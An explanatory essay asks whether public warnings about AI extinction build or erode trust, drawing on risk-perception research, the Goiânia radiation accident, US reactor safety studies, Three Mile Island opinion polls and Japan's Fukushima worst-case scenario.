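# Does publicly airing worst-case AI scenarios build or erode public trust?

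## What the claim says and how public alarm spreads

A worst-case scenario describes the most severe outcome that someone thinks possible, with or without giving its probability. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), that outcome is usually human extinction. Since the early 2020s, company heads, academic researchers and campaigners have issued extinction warnings, meaning public statements that AI could kill all or most people. They disagree widely about how likely this is, and they and their critics disagree about how the warnings affect the people who hear them.

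That disagreement is older than AI. Nuclear engineers, geneticists and vaccine officials all had to decide how much to say publicly about the worst their technology could do. Since the 1970s, psychologists, sociologists and geographers have studied how the public responds to news of danger. Their work on risk perception supplies much of the evidence on the question and nearly all the terms used to discuss it.

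### The claim and its rival

Those who favour speaking openly hold that an institution earns trust by telling people the worst it knows. They often add that it earns legitimacy, the public's belief that an institution has the right to make its decisions. The best case for this holds even if no one feels calmer afterwards. Dangers tend to come out eventually, and when they do, an institution that offered reassurance looks dishonest or incompetent. A warning also works against the speaker's interests, particularly if the speaker has a product to sell, so listeners can reasonably take it as a sign of honesty. People who heard the worst in advance, and had a say in what happened next, have less cause to reject the decision even if it went against them.

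Some evidence supports the part about reassurance. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) summarises British workshops on methods for taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Participants judged these methods partly by their memories of fracking for gas, and complained, "but they told us it was safe". Their distrust over fracking had carried over to assurances about carbon removal.

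In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) report that risk researchers agree a lack of transparency reduces trust, but that there is little evidence that openness about scientific uncertainty increases it. Anyone who argues that candour builds trust because secrecy damages it is assuming that the second effect implies the first.

The more careful version of the opposing view is that when a speaker calls a catastrophe possible but unlikely, and avoidable with certain precautions, listeners remember only the catastrophe. Useful applications then suffer along with dangerous ones. The speaker may also lose credibility, because a disaster that doesn't happen looks like a false alarm even if precautions prevented it. Bearth and Siegrist note that when strict measures stop an outbreak, people may decide that health authorities overreacted and trust them less. Their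 review also covers research in which hearing about the risks of nanotechnology lowered people's trust in industry leaders, and lower trust was associated with lower acceptance of the technology. On this view, an extinction warning is liable to backfire, moving its audience in the opposite direction from the one the speaker intended. The two views conflict most visibly over AI companies that warn about their own products.

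### One warning, three results

Both sides can be right about the same warning. Suppose a company sells an AI system that runs a city's water supply. Its chief scientist goes on local television and says that, in the worst case, an attacker could use the system to poison the city. Pollsters question residents a week before the broadcast and again a week after, with these (invented) results:

| Residents who... | Before | After |
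| --- | --- | --- |
| think a mass poisoning is a serious possibility | 15% | 45% |
| would rely on what the chief scientist says about the system | 30% | 50% |
| would let the city go on using the system | 60% | 35% |

The top row measures perceived risk, or how likely or severe people think a harm is. The middle row measures trust in the speaker, the willingness to rely on a person or body because it seems competent, honest or caring. The bottom row measures acceptance, the willingness to use a technology, live near it or allow it. Supporters of open warnings can point to the scientist's 20-point gain, and opponents can point to the system's 25-point loss, so the question of whether the broadcast "built trust" needs a separate answer for each row.

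None of the rows covers legitimacy. A resident may believe everything the scientist said and still conclude that a private company has no right to decide how the city gets its water. Whether the broadcast backfired also depends on its purpose. It backfired if the scientist hoped to keep the contract, but if the goal was to make the city demand stricter tests before going further, the drop in acceptance may have been intended.

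In real surveys, perceived risk, trust and acceptance do not always change together. One study that Bearth and Siegrist review tracked opinion during a burst of alarming coverage of genetically modified food and found that perceived risk rose but trust in regulators did not change. After the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, falling acceptance of nuclear power was more closely associated with a fall in its perceived benefits than with a rise in its perceived risk. Nor does greater trust always go with lower perceived risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people with high general trust saw less risk of infection, while people with high social trust, meaning trust in those in charge, saw more. With floods and earthquakes, people who trusted the authorities were less willing to take precautions themselves.

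### From an accident to an alarm

The best-known account of how news of a danger spreads is the social amplification of risk framework (SARF). Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor cause great public concern and large economic losses, while others that experts rate as serious cause hardly any. They took the term "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers weakening a signal as well as strengthening it.

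Their paper reached the journal in October 1987, weeks after a radiation accident in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. It doesn't use Goiânia as an example, but the accident closely fits the steps it describes. The anthropologist John Petterson spent two weeks there at the height of the panic, in November 1987, and returned in April 1988. Most of what follows comes from his account in *The Reality of Perception* (Petterson, 1988).

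The sequence starts with a risk event, which makes a hazard visible and sets off reports about it. On 13 September 1987 two scavengers entered an abandoned clinic in Goiânia and found a machine for treating cancer patients. They took its steel cylinder to a junkyard, broke it open and sawed through the capsule inside, which held about 100 grams of a glowing substance, caesium-137. Children spread it on their skin. Nearly two weeks passed before anyone recognised the resulting illnesses as radiation poisoning. *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists four deaths, 28 people with radiation burns and seven demolished homes. Petterson counts 249 cases of contamination, 128 of them on clothing only, and remarks that in deaths and injuries alone the event was no worse than many industrial accidents.

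The signal that spreads from the event is information about the risk, which people get from experience or from others. A message can carry facts, conclusions, value judgements and symbols, and Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols changes its force the most. At Goiânia, the decisive signal was the news media's announcement that the source was radioactive. People had already passed the lethal powder from house to house for days without public alarm, so much of the harm came before the fear.

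Risk messages pass through amplification stations, which are people, groups or institutions that receive a message, rework it and pass it on. Scientists, regulators, newspapers, campaign groups and circles of friends can all be stations. Each one filters the message, draws conclusions, attaches values, discusses it with peers and decides what to do. The message can change both when a station interprets it and when the station passes it on. In the Goiânia accident, some stations had interests of their own. Petterson says that competing Brazilian states played up the accident to push down the price of nearly everything produced in Goiás, the surrounding state. A politician from the Brazilian Green party arranged for a German physicist to investigate, and the press printed radiation readings that Petterson calls grossly exaggerated.

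Kasperson and colleagues place amplification at two stages. One is the transfer of information, where the amount of coverage, how dramatic it is, the degree of dispute over the facts, and the associations of the words used all matter. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is accurate. Balanced coverage may not help much, and the paper cites the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Open dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard and lowers the credibility of official spokespeople.

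In the other stage, the response, people interpret what they have heard and act on it. They rely on mental shortcuts, take cues from the groups they belong to, and consider what the event suggests about future dangers, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting disturbance because people understand trains, while a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause a great deal if people read it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control.

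An event can have high signal value without hurting anyone. The 1988 examples include a dispute over an epidemiological study, a regulator or company official resigning on grounds of conscience, and an official statement that a contaminant in drinking water poses very little risk compared with other things. Kasperson and colleagues expected the public to take the resignation as evidence of concealment, and the comparison as evidence that the managers do not care about the people they may harm. These are conjectures, and the paper cites no survey to support them. They still matter for AI because almost everything the public knows about the risk of extinction comes from what people say about it.

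At Goiânia, the national nuclear commission opened monitoring stations while officials, by Petterson's account, worked hard to discourage people from using them. Over two months, more than 112,000 people came to a station in a stadium, according to the IAEA; Petterson's total is 125,000. Either figure is more than one resident in ten. ORAU, an American university consortium, reports that 74 per cent of those monitored came unprompted, out of fear of radiation. Among the first 60,000, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated.

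Buyers also reacted. Within two weeks of the announcement, the wholesale value of the state's farm output had fallen by half, although the main crops grew outside the city and none had been shown to be contaminated. Prices of textiles, clothing and other manufactured goods fell by about 40 per cent. Petterson estimated that officially recorded sales in October and November were down 30 per cent on average, a loss of perhaps $20 million, and thought that losses on unrecorded sales were several times as large. Hotel occupancy at Caldas Novas, a nearby hot-spring resort, dropped by about 35 per cent.

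Consequences that spread beyond the first harm are called ripple effects, after the rings from a stone dropped into a pond. They can affect a whole industry. In one of the 1988 examples, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25 per cent. The Goiânia accident affected national policy. The state of Rio de Janeiro, a large user of nuclear materials, quickly outlawed the burial of nuclear waste there, and other states began similar moves. Some ripple effects reduced danger. According to *Goiania's Legacy*, published by the International Radiation Protection Association, Brazil's request for an international review led to more open reporting of radiological accidents. Authorities have since considered replacing caesium chloride,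 the powder in the capsule, with safer sources.

Hotels in São Paulo and Manaus also turned away residents of Goiânia, airline pilots refused to carry them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia plates. ORAU also reports that local people protested against the burial of coffins in the cemetery, and that some physicians refused to help victims. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates saying they were not contaminated. This is stigma, a lasting mark on a place, product or technology that makes people avoid it whatever its measured risk. The idea later became central to research on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada's nuclear waste office helped pay for the 1988 paper.

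In the opposite process, attenuation, a hazard draws less concern than expert assessments would suggest, as with indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt. Attenuation can begin inside an expert body. In 1984, amid public worry about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those routes of exposure to a fumigant called ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but nothing about exposure through the air.

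Petterson's figures need some care because they come from interviews and local agencies, with no comparison region to show what prices would have done anyway, and rival traders had reasons to make matters worse. Petterson also ran a firm that did contract research on nuclear and hazardous waste disposal, and he presented Goiânia as a case that might convince sceptical regulators that perceived risk has real costs. Still, falls this large within two weeks of an announcement are unlikely to have had another main cause. Goiânia cannot settle whether open warnings help or hurt, because officials there were trying to calm people down, which did not work.

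### What happens to a message on the way

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) recorded what people told one another, which nobody did at Goiânia. Their experiment arranged 154 people, most of them in their early twenties, in 14 chains. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven with food additives, which they dread less. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words altogether, that gave a balanced account of its topic's dangers and advantages, then wrote a message for the next person. That person saw only the message and wrote another, and so on down the chain.

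Every chain split into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person received only the previous message. In the other, the sixth person also read the original four articles. Both branches continued to an eighth person.

Coders counted the positive and negative statements in each message and calculated the share that were negative. This share was higher late in the chains than early on, and across all positions it averaged 74 per cent for nuclear energy and 65 per cent for food additives. Participants rated the danger of their topic before and after taking part, and their ratings rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, about equally for the two topics. Ratings tended to change most among participants who received the most negative messages, and changed less among those who already knew something about the topic.

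Rereading the original articles made people's messages more accurate but not more balanced. Distortion was 20 per cent among those who reread the articles and 61 per cent among those who did not. In the nuclear chains, however, the negative share stayed well above its starting level in both branches, and the branches did not differ reliably. But there were only seven nuclear chains, so a modest correction could easily have gone undetected.

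Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that negativity grows faster for a dreaded topic is also weaker than it looks. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains and not along the others, but the difference between the two rises was far from significant. Fear also doesn't always make people pass on more alarm. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues mention an experiment in which people under stress reported less concern about an invented risk and played it down when they shared it.

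Jagiello and Hills counted any mention of a way to reduce the risk as a positive statement, and the share of positive statements shrank as messages were passed along. If someone says that AI could kill everyone and then explains how to prevent it, the warning will probably spread further than the explanation. The study did not measure the speaker's reputation, since participants rated the danger and not the person who had written to them.

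### Why bad news weighs more

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) proposes the asymmetry principle, which holds that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-authored the 1988 framework, gave four reasons. First, people notice accidents and lies because they are definite events, whereas safe management mostly consists of nothing happening. Second, bad events carry more weight than good ones even when people notice both. Third, people find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Fourth, people who distrust an institution avoid it and assume the worst about whatever it does next, which sustains their distrust. Slovic saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than as a product of public ignorance.

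Under the principle, bad news about a technology should damage trust in whoever manages it and raise the credibility of whoever reports it, so the principle isn't always a reason to keep quiet. When an AI company warns of extinction, it is both manager and messenger, and the principle does not clearly predict whether trust in the company will rise or fall.

The question is difficult partly because "trust" covers two attitudes. *When people see me, they know me; they trust what I say*, a study of warnings about wildfire smoke, separates social trust, which rests on the relationship between two parties, from confidence, which rests on the other party's past behaviour. A passenger can have confidence in an airline because its planes keep landing, without knowing what its directors care about. Social trust matters where people cannot check performance themselves. InterPARES Trust reproduces a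 definition from 2000 that describes it as the willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine or public safety.

Trust and confidence may be lost in different ways. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* sets out the view of Earle and colleagues that trust based on shared values is resilient, and that good and bad news move it to a similar degree. Confidence depends on meeting a standard, so one failure can destroy it. On this reading, Slovic was likely to get a lopsided result because he measured confidence rather than trust, and did so for nuclear power, a technology many people already feared. Later studies have tested the principle, including *New Information and Social Trust* (2002).

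The distinction suggests that a warning about AI could raise one attitude and lower the other. The speaker shows concern for the listener's life, which appeals to shared values. But an engineer who says that the firm's own product might kill everyone also admits to not having it under control, which undermines the impression of competence. It is uncertain how much either effect matters. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of respondents, and that most of the research consists of surveys, which provide little evidence about cause.

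### The missing baseline

Critics have objected since 1988 that SARF provides no baseline for judging whether a risk has been amplified, as the input signal does for a real amplifier. To show that a hazard receives too much attention, an analyst needs some measure of the right amount. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 essay by a risk researcher, restates this objection, which Arie Rip and Steve Rayner made when the framework first appeared. A researcher can count how often Twitter users mention the Zika virus, but can't tell from the count alone whether they mention it too often.

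The essay adds that the labels have political uses. Calling a concern "amplified" discredits the people who hold it, and calling a hazard "attenuated" is a way of demanding action on it. People tend to agree on which label fits only after the event, as with Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats that burned in 2017. The amplifier metaphor also confuses how much attention a risk gets with how dangerous it is. A hazard may do more harm precisely because everyone ignores it.

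In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues denied that a "true" risk exists apart from a socially "distorted" one. They argued that public reaction is part of what makes a risk large or small, and that it can correct a technical estimate that leaves out lost livelihoods or unfairness. Their argument is only half convincing, because the same paper still uses expert opinion as the baseline. It opens with risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" and illustrates attenuation with hazards that the public underestimates.

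Busby and Duckett later dropped the baseline altogether, treating no group's view as the standard. They study how groups that disagree about a risk interpret one another's reactions. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this work had addressed the criticism. But an analyst who adopts this approach can no longer say whether the alarm was justified, only describe the dispute over it.

The other standing complaint is that SARF describes more than it predicts. If a loud reaction counts as amplification and a muted one as attenuation, almost any outcome fits the framework. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found SARF useful for raising research questions but unable to explain coherently and fully how the media affect people. A study of the American opioid crisis, summarised in the 2022 review, found that the framework helped to organise the history but not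 to decide whether society had responded appropriately.

Defenders reply that a framework can be useful without being a predictive theory, and they have some evidence that amplification follows regular patterns. *Social amplification of risk*, a separate study with nearly the same title as the 1988 paper, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification is systematically related to characteristics of the risks and events. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, gives the rule of thumb that events people dread or poorly understand have the most potential for ripple effects. That is at least a rough prediction, and it implies that news about AI catastrophe, which many people dread and find hard to understand, should spread far beyond its starting point.

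For AI, the baseline problem is much harder to get around than the prediction problem. At Goiânia, a Geiger counter could show who was contaminated, so Petterson could say confidently that the 5,000 people with rashes and vomiting did not have radiation sickness. Long records of deaths provide a similar baseline for smoking, but no such record could exist for extinction by AI. Specialists put the chance anywhere from close to zero to more likely than not, and they share no method for settling the disagreement. The same level of public fear therefore counts as amplified by one expert's estimate and attenuated by another's.

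Bearth and Siegrist also argue that anyone who defines the right level of concern implies whom the public should trust. With AI, that means taking sides in the argument the warning is about. Pollsters and experimenters can avoid this by recording whether perceived risk, trust in the speaker and acceptance rose or fell after a warning, without judging how frightened people should have been.

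## Reactor accident studies, published and withheld, 1957 to 2012

Nuclear power is a good place to look for such changes because governments have been calculating its worst cases since the 1950s, and pollsters have been asking about it for even longer. Officials published some of these calculations and withheld others. They did not choose at random which to release, and accidents, an oil crisis and a recession also affected opinion, so any comparison between the two groups is rough.

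### A worst case without odds

In 1957 the US Congress was working on a law about compensation for reactor accidents and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the calculation for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The resulting report was *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

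Brookhaven assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, located 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. In the scenario, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and then both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, failed. On these assumptions, up to 3,400 people would die and 43,000 would be injured. Property damage would reach $7 billion, and radioactive material could contaminate as much as 150,000 square miles, an area almost as large as California.

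The study had no calculated probability for these numbers. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". Thomas Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

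The publication of WASH-740 in 1957 did no visible harm at first. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, cites a February 1956 poll in which 69 per cent of Americans had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. In the spring of 1960, 64 per cent favoured using atomic power to make electricity and 6 per cent were against. The two polls asked different questions, and many respondents had probably never heard of the study, so the results can only rule out a collapse in support. Walker traces the public's lasting fear of radiation to the argument over fallout from bomb tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

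WASH-740 caused the AEC more trouble later, when opponents of nuclear power began citing its casualty figures. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the agency in the 1970s, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update to WASH-740, presumably hoping for lower estimates. But reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the new estimates were much worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

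The AEC tried to soften these figures by estimating how likely a major accident was. It hired a contractor, Planning Research Corporation, which had little operating data. The contractor could only say that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, roughly the number the AEC later forecast for the year 2000, that limit allowed for two major accidents a year. A second method gave odds so small that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. AEC staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

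But people outside the AEC knew the update existed. The agency refused requests for it from anti-nuclear groups and then from Senator Mike Gravel, promising him a completely new study instead. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders decided they had to release the update.

By then the agency was in a worse position to explain the figures. Opposition to reactors had been local and scattered in the mid-1960s, but by 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had told about three million television viewers that the risks of a catastrophe outweighed the benefits of nuclear power. Yet the public still accepted nuclear power after this release too. In August 1975 a Harris poll found 63 per cent of Americans in favour of expanding it and 19 per cent opposed. The same poll found much weaker support for an individual plant if Nader opposed it. Some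 people, then, seem to have cared more about who gave the warning than about what the government's own worst case contained.

### Putting odds on a meltdown

The AEC had another reason for wanting probabilities. Until 1966 its engineers had counted on the containment to stay intact in any accident, so that even the worst would harm nobody. They then realised that a melting core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that nuclear experts then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too unlikely to make reactors unsafe.

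In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to calculate how unlikely a severe reactor accident was. His Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, relied on fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of broken valves, lost power and human mistakes that could produce it. Analysts give each failure a probability and combine the probabilities. If an accident requires two independent pumps to fail, and each fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000.

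That sum is valid only if the failures are independent. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists the fire as an example of how experts overlook routes to disaster.

The AEC hoped the study would help it politically. Its general manager thought it would "bury WASH-740", according to notes kept by a staff member. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted estimating casualties at all, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." But he liked the idea of comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and lifts, and these comparisons became the study's executive summary.

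The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version of the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. In the summary, the commission stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. A footnote explained that the reactor figures covered only deaths soon after an accident, which left out cancers that would appear years later. The press release put a nearby resident's chance of a fatal injury in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

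The draft study by Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, or one meltdown every 170 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The team had expected to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Most of the risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once. The team still expected few deaths, because most meltdowns would release little radiation.

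Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the fault-tree method and called the study a substantial advance, but found that the summary described the report poorly and that the study team had sometimes ignored or evaded valid criticism. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in them. Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe and should not have been attached to the report.

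On 18 January 1979 the commission accepted these findings. In its policy statement on the Lewis report (1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable, though it continued to support the method.

The panel's conclusion allowed that reactors might be safer than Rasmussen had calculated, but the public was unlikely to understand it that way. *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that the government had been "forced to rethink just how safe nuclear power is". Four days after the policy statement, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, urged fellow commissioners to explain publicly why the agency licensed reactors at all, which he said they "should have done long since".

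WASH-1400 is thus a poor test of whether candour about a worst case builds trust, because its most public part was designed to reassure. The NRC had to retract that reassurance. A warning might also have to be retracted if the odds given with it prove unreliable, but admitting uncertainty may not be welcome either. Walker describes a hearing where the physicist Hans Bethe, a strong supporter of nuclear power, admitted he did not know for certain that reactor safety systems would work as designed. A woman in the audience murmured, "they really don't have the answers, do they?"

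### Three Mile Island

On 16 March 1979 *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a corporate cover-up, opened in more than 600 American cinemas. Twelve days later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and partly melted. About 140,000 people fled, according to Retro Report's *Nuclear meltdowns raised fears but growing energy needs may outweigh them*, and engineers discovered only five years later that half the fuel had melted. The containment prevented a large release of radiation. According to Wellock, WASH-1400 had identified the weaknesses that led to the accident, but that part of the study had been neglected.

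The table gives poll results from Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, and from Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears*.

| Question | Before the accident | Just after | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build more plants: lead of supporters over opponents (Harris) | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points, January 1980 |
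| Plants are "not so safe" (Harris) | 28%, October 1978 | 30% | not given |
| Against a plant in one's own area (Gallup) | 45%, June 1976 | 60% | 73%, June 1986 |
| Cut back operations until rules are stricter (Gallup) | 40%, June 1976 | 66% | 55%, 1980 |

After the meltdown, support for building new reactors fell sharply and then partly recovered, while perceived risk, at least on the Harris question, hardly changed. The share calling plants "very safe" fell by five points, but most of those people seem to have moved to "somewhat safe". The question offered only three answers, so respondents may have become more worried without changing theirs.

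Much of the public's turn against local plants probably came before the accident, although Gallup's figures seem to show that the accident caused it. In October 1978 Harris found 56 per cent opposed to a plant in their community and 35 per cent in favour. CBS News and the *New York Times* got almost the same answers when they repeated the question shortly after the accident. The industry's decline had also started before the accident. US utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 between 1975 and 1978, and Walker attributes much of the fall to higher borrowing costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

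Support for new plants recovered over the summer and led opposition by 19 points in August, then fell again when a presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, published its report in late October. Opponents outnumbered supporters twice that autumn. No second accident had occurred, so renewed coverage of the first is the most likely explanation. Officials who publish a thorough account of what went wrong will apparently lose some public acceptance, at least for a few months.

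People who had just lived through the same alarm still distinguished between the institutions involved. In poll after poll, majorities accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, of hiding the danger. The NRC did better, with 44 per cent rating its performance positively and 41 per cent negatively. No matching figures exist from before the accident, so these polls cannot show how much trust either body lost.

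### What people mean by risk

During these years, psychologists in Oregon tried to find out why nuclear power frightened the public much more than it frightened engineers. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Participants then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The lay participants were students and members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club, a community organisation. A group of risk experts did the same task.

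The students and the League members ranked nuclear power riskiest, above smoking, handguns and motorcycles. The Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts' scores followed estimates of annual deaths so closely that the psychologists concluded experts saw risk and annual deaths as much the same thing. Lay people's scores followed the death estimates only loosely.

The difference came largely from what people expected in a bad year. Almost 40 per cent of lay respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. WASH-1400 estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

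Many lay estimates of how bad the worst accident could be were closer to one official estimate than the official estimates were to each other. The AEC's update of WASH-740 had put the worst case at 45,000 deaths, while Rasmussen's figure was 3,300, which left out later cancers. Lay people and experts disagreed far more clearly about likelihood, since many opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetime.

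Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people faced the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many at once. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar and much less dreadful. The ratings were so strongly correlated that the psychologists could reduce them to two factors, which Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, calls dread risk and unknown risk. Nuclear power scored high on both. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects.

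This helps to explain why Rasmussen's odds persuaded so few people. Someone who fears a disaster because it would be large, imposed from outside and beyond their control learns nothing about those qualities from odds of one in five billion.

The samples were small and local. In *Images of disaster*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1979) say that most of their data came from surveys at the University of Oregon and surveys of League members in Eugene, and that they did not sample the general public. The Active Club's ranking is a reason to doubt that all Americans put nuclear power first.

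### Does discussing a disaster make it seem likelier?

The same psychologists proposed the availability heuristic as an explanation. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it. This shortcut usually works, because common events are easy to remember. But anything that makes a rare disaster easier to picture, including a published worst case, should then make it seem more probable, even if the point was that it was improbable.

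Slovic and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe. The engineer goes through every way radioactive material could escape and explains why each is unlikely. The audience may leave thinking, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong."

Their evidence for this is mostly indirect. In one study, people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They overestimated tornadoes, floods and murder, and underestimated diabetes and stroke. Even after allowing for the true death rates, the estimates correlated strongly (0.89 and 0.85) with the number of deaths from each cause reported in two newspapers. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that newspapers might be following their readers' concerns instead of shaping them.

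An experiment about cars is closer to the engineer's talk. Students saw a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some saw a tree with half of the main branches missing. The missing failures belonged under "all other problems", whose share should have risen from about 8 per cent to 47 per cent, but the students raised it only to 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made almost the same mistake. In a follow-up, people who saw the full tree, which listed more causes, gave higher estimates of how often cars fail to start than people who saw a shortened tree.

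However, a car that won't start is a familiar problem that frightens nobody. Jagiello and Hills's message chains did deal with nuclear energy, but the messages grew more negative as people passed them on, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of imagining an accident from the effect of hearing a one-sided account of it.

The polls give less support to the argument that being able to picture a disaster is enough to make it seem more likely. In the spring of 1979 Americans had a hit film about a meltdown, then a real one, then weeks of news about how much worse it could have been, yet the share calling reactors "not so safe" rose by only two points. One possible defence is that Americans could already picture such a disaster. In 1975, 39 per cent had told Harris that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", which is physically impossible in such a reactor.

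Resources for the Future also found that people responded to safety assurances. Across 12 poll questions about building more plants, opposition varied by up to 40 points depending on how much safety assurance the wording included. Between 67 and 75 per cent wanted a pause until safety questions had been answered, while only 21 to 26 per cent objected to new licences if the government insisted on better standards. These results suggest that people consider precautions as well as the possible catastrophe.

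The engineer's listeners may also be reasoning sensibly. If they thought there were two ways for waste to escape and have just heard about ten, they have some reason to think the danger is greater than before. Whether their new estimate is too high depends on how low the old one was. Slovic and colleagues partly agree. They say the same habit of mind can keep experts from noticing failures missing from the diagram, and they decline to say which side is right about reactors. Their argument is plausible for an audience that has never thought about a hazard, but the American polls suggest the effect is weaker once the danger is familiar.

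### The scenario for Tokyo

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, chair of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, for a worst-case scenario, which Kondo delivered on 25 March.

The Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke report's worst scenario* (2012) describes the sequence Kondo assumed. Another hydrogen explosion damages reactor 1, and the radiation forces every worker to leave. With nobody to repair them, the cooling systems at reactors 1, 2 and 3 fail. At reactor 4, spent fuel melts through the concrete of its storage pool. Kondo also assumed that the wind blows steadily in one direction and that hills and valleys have no effect.

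Kondo applied the evacuation limits used after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which depend on the amount of caesium-137 on the ground. Compulsory evacuation might extend as far as 170 kilometres from the plant. Out to 250 kilometres, an area that included Tokyo, the government would have to help anyone who chose to leave. *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario* (Associated Press, 2012) reported that 35 million people lived in Tokyo and its suburbs, and that some places might have stayed unsafe for decades. The evacuation zone at the time had a radius of 20 kilometres, and 59,000 people had left it.

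Kondo later called the document "total fiction" in The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), saying it was written to help officials prevent the crisis from getting worse. But the document described each of the failures as possible at the time, and two weeks into the disaster nobody knew whether the emergency measures would work.

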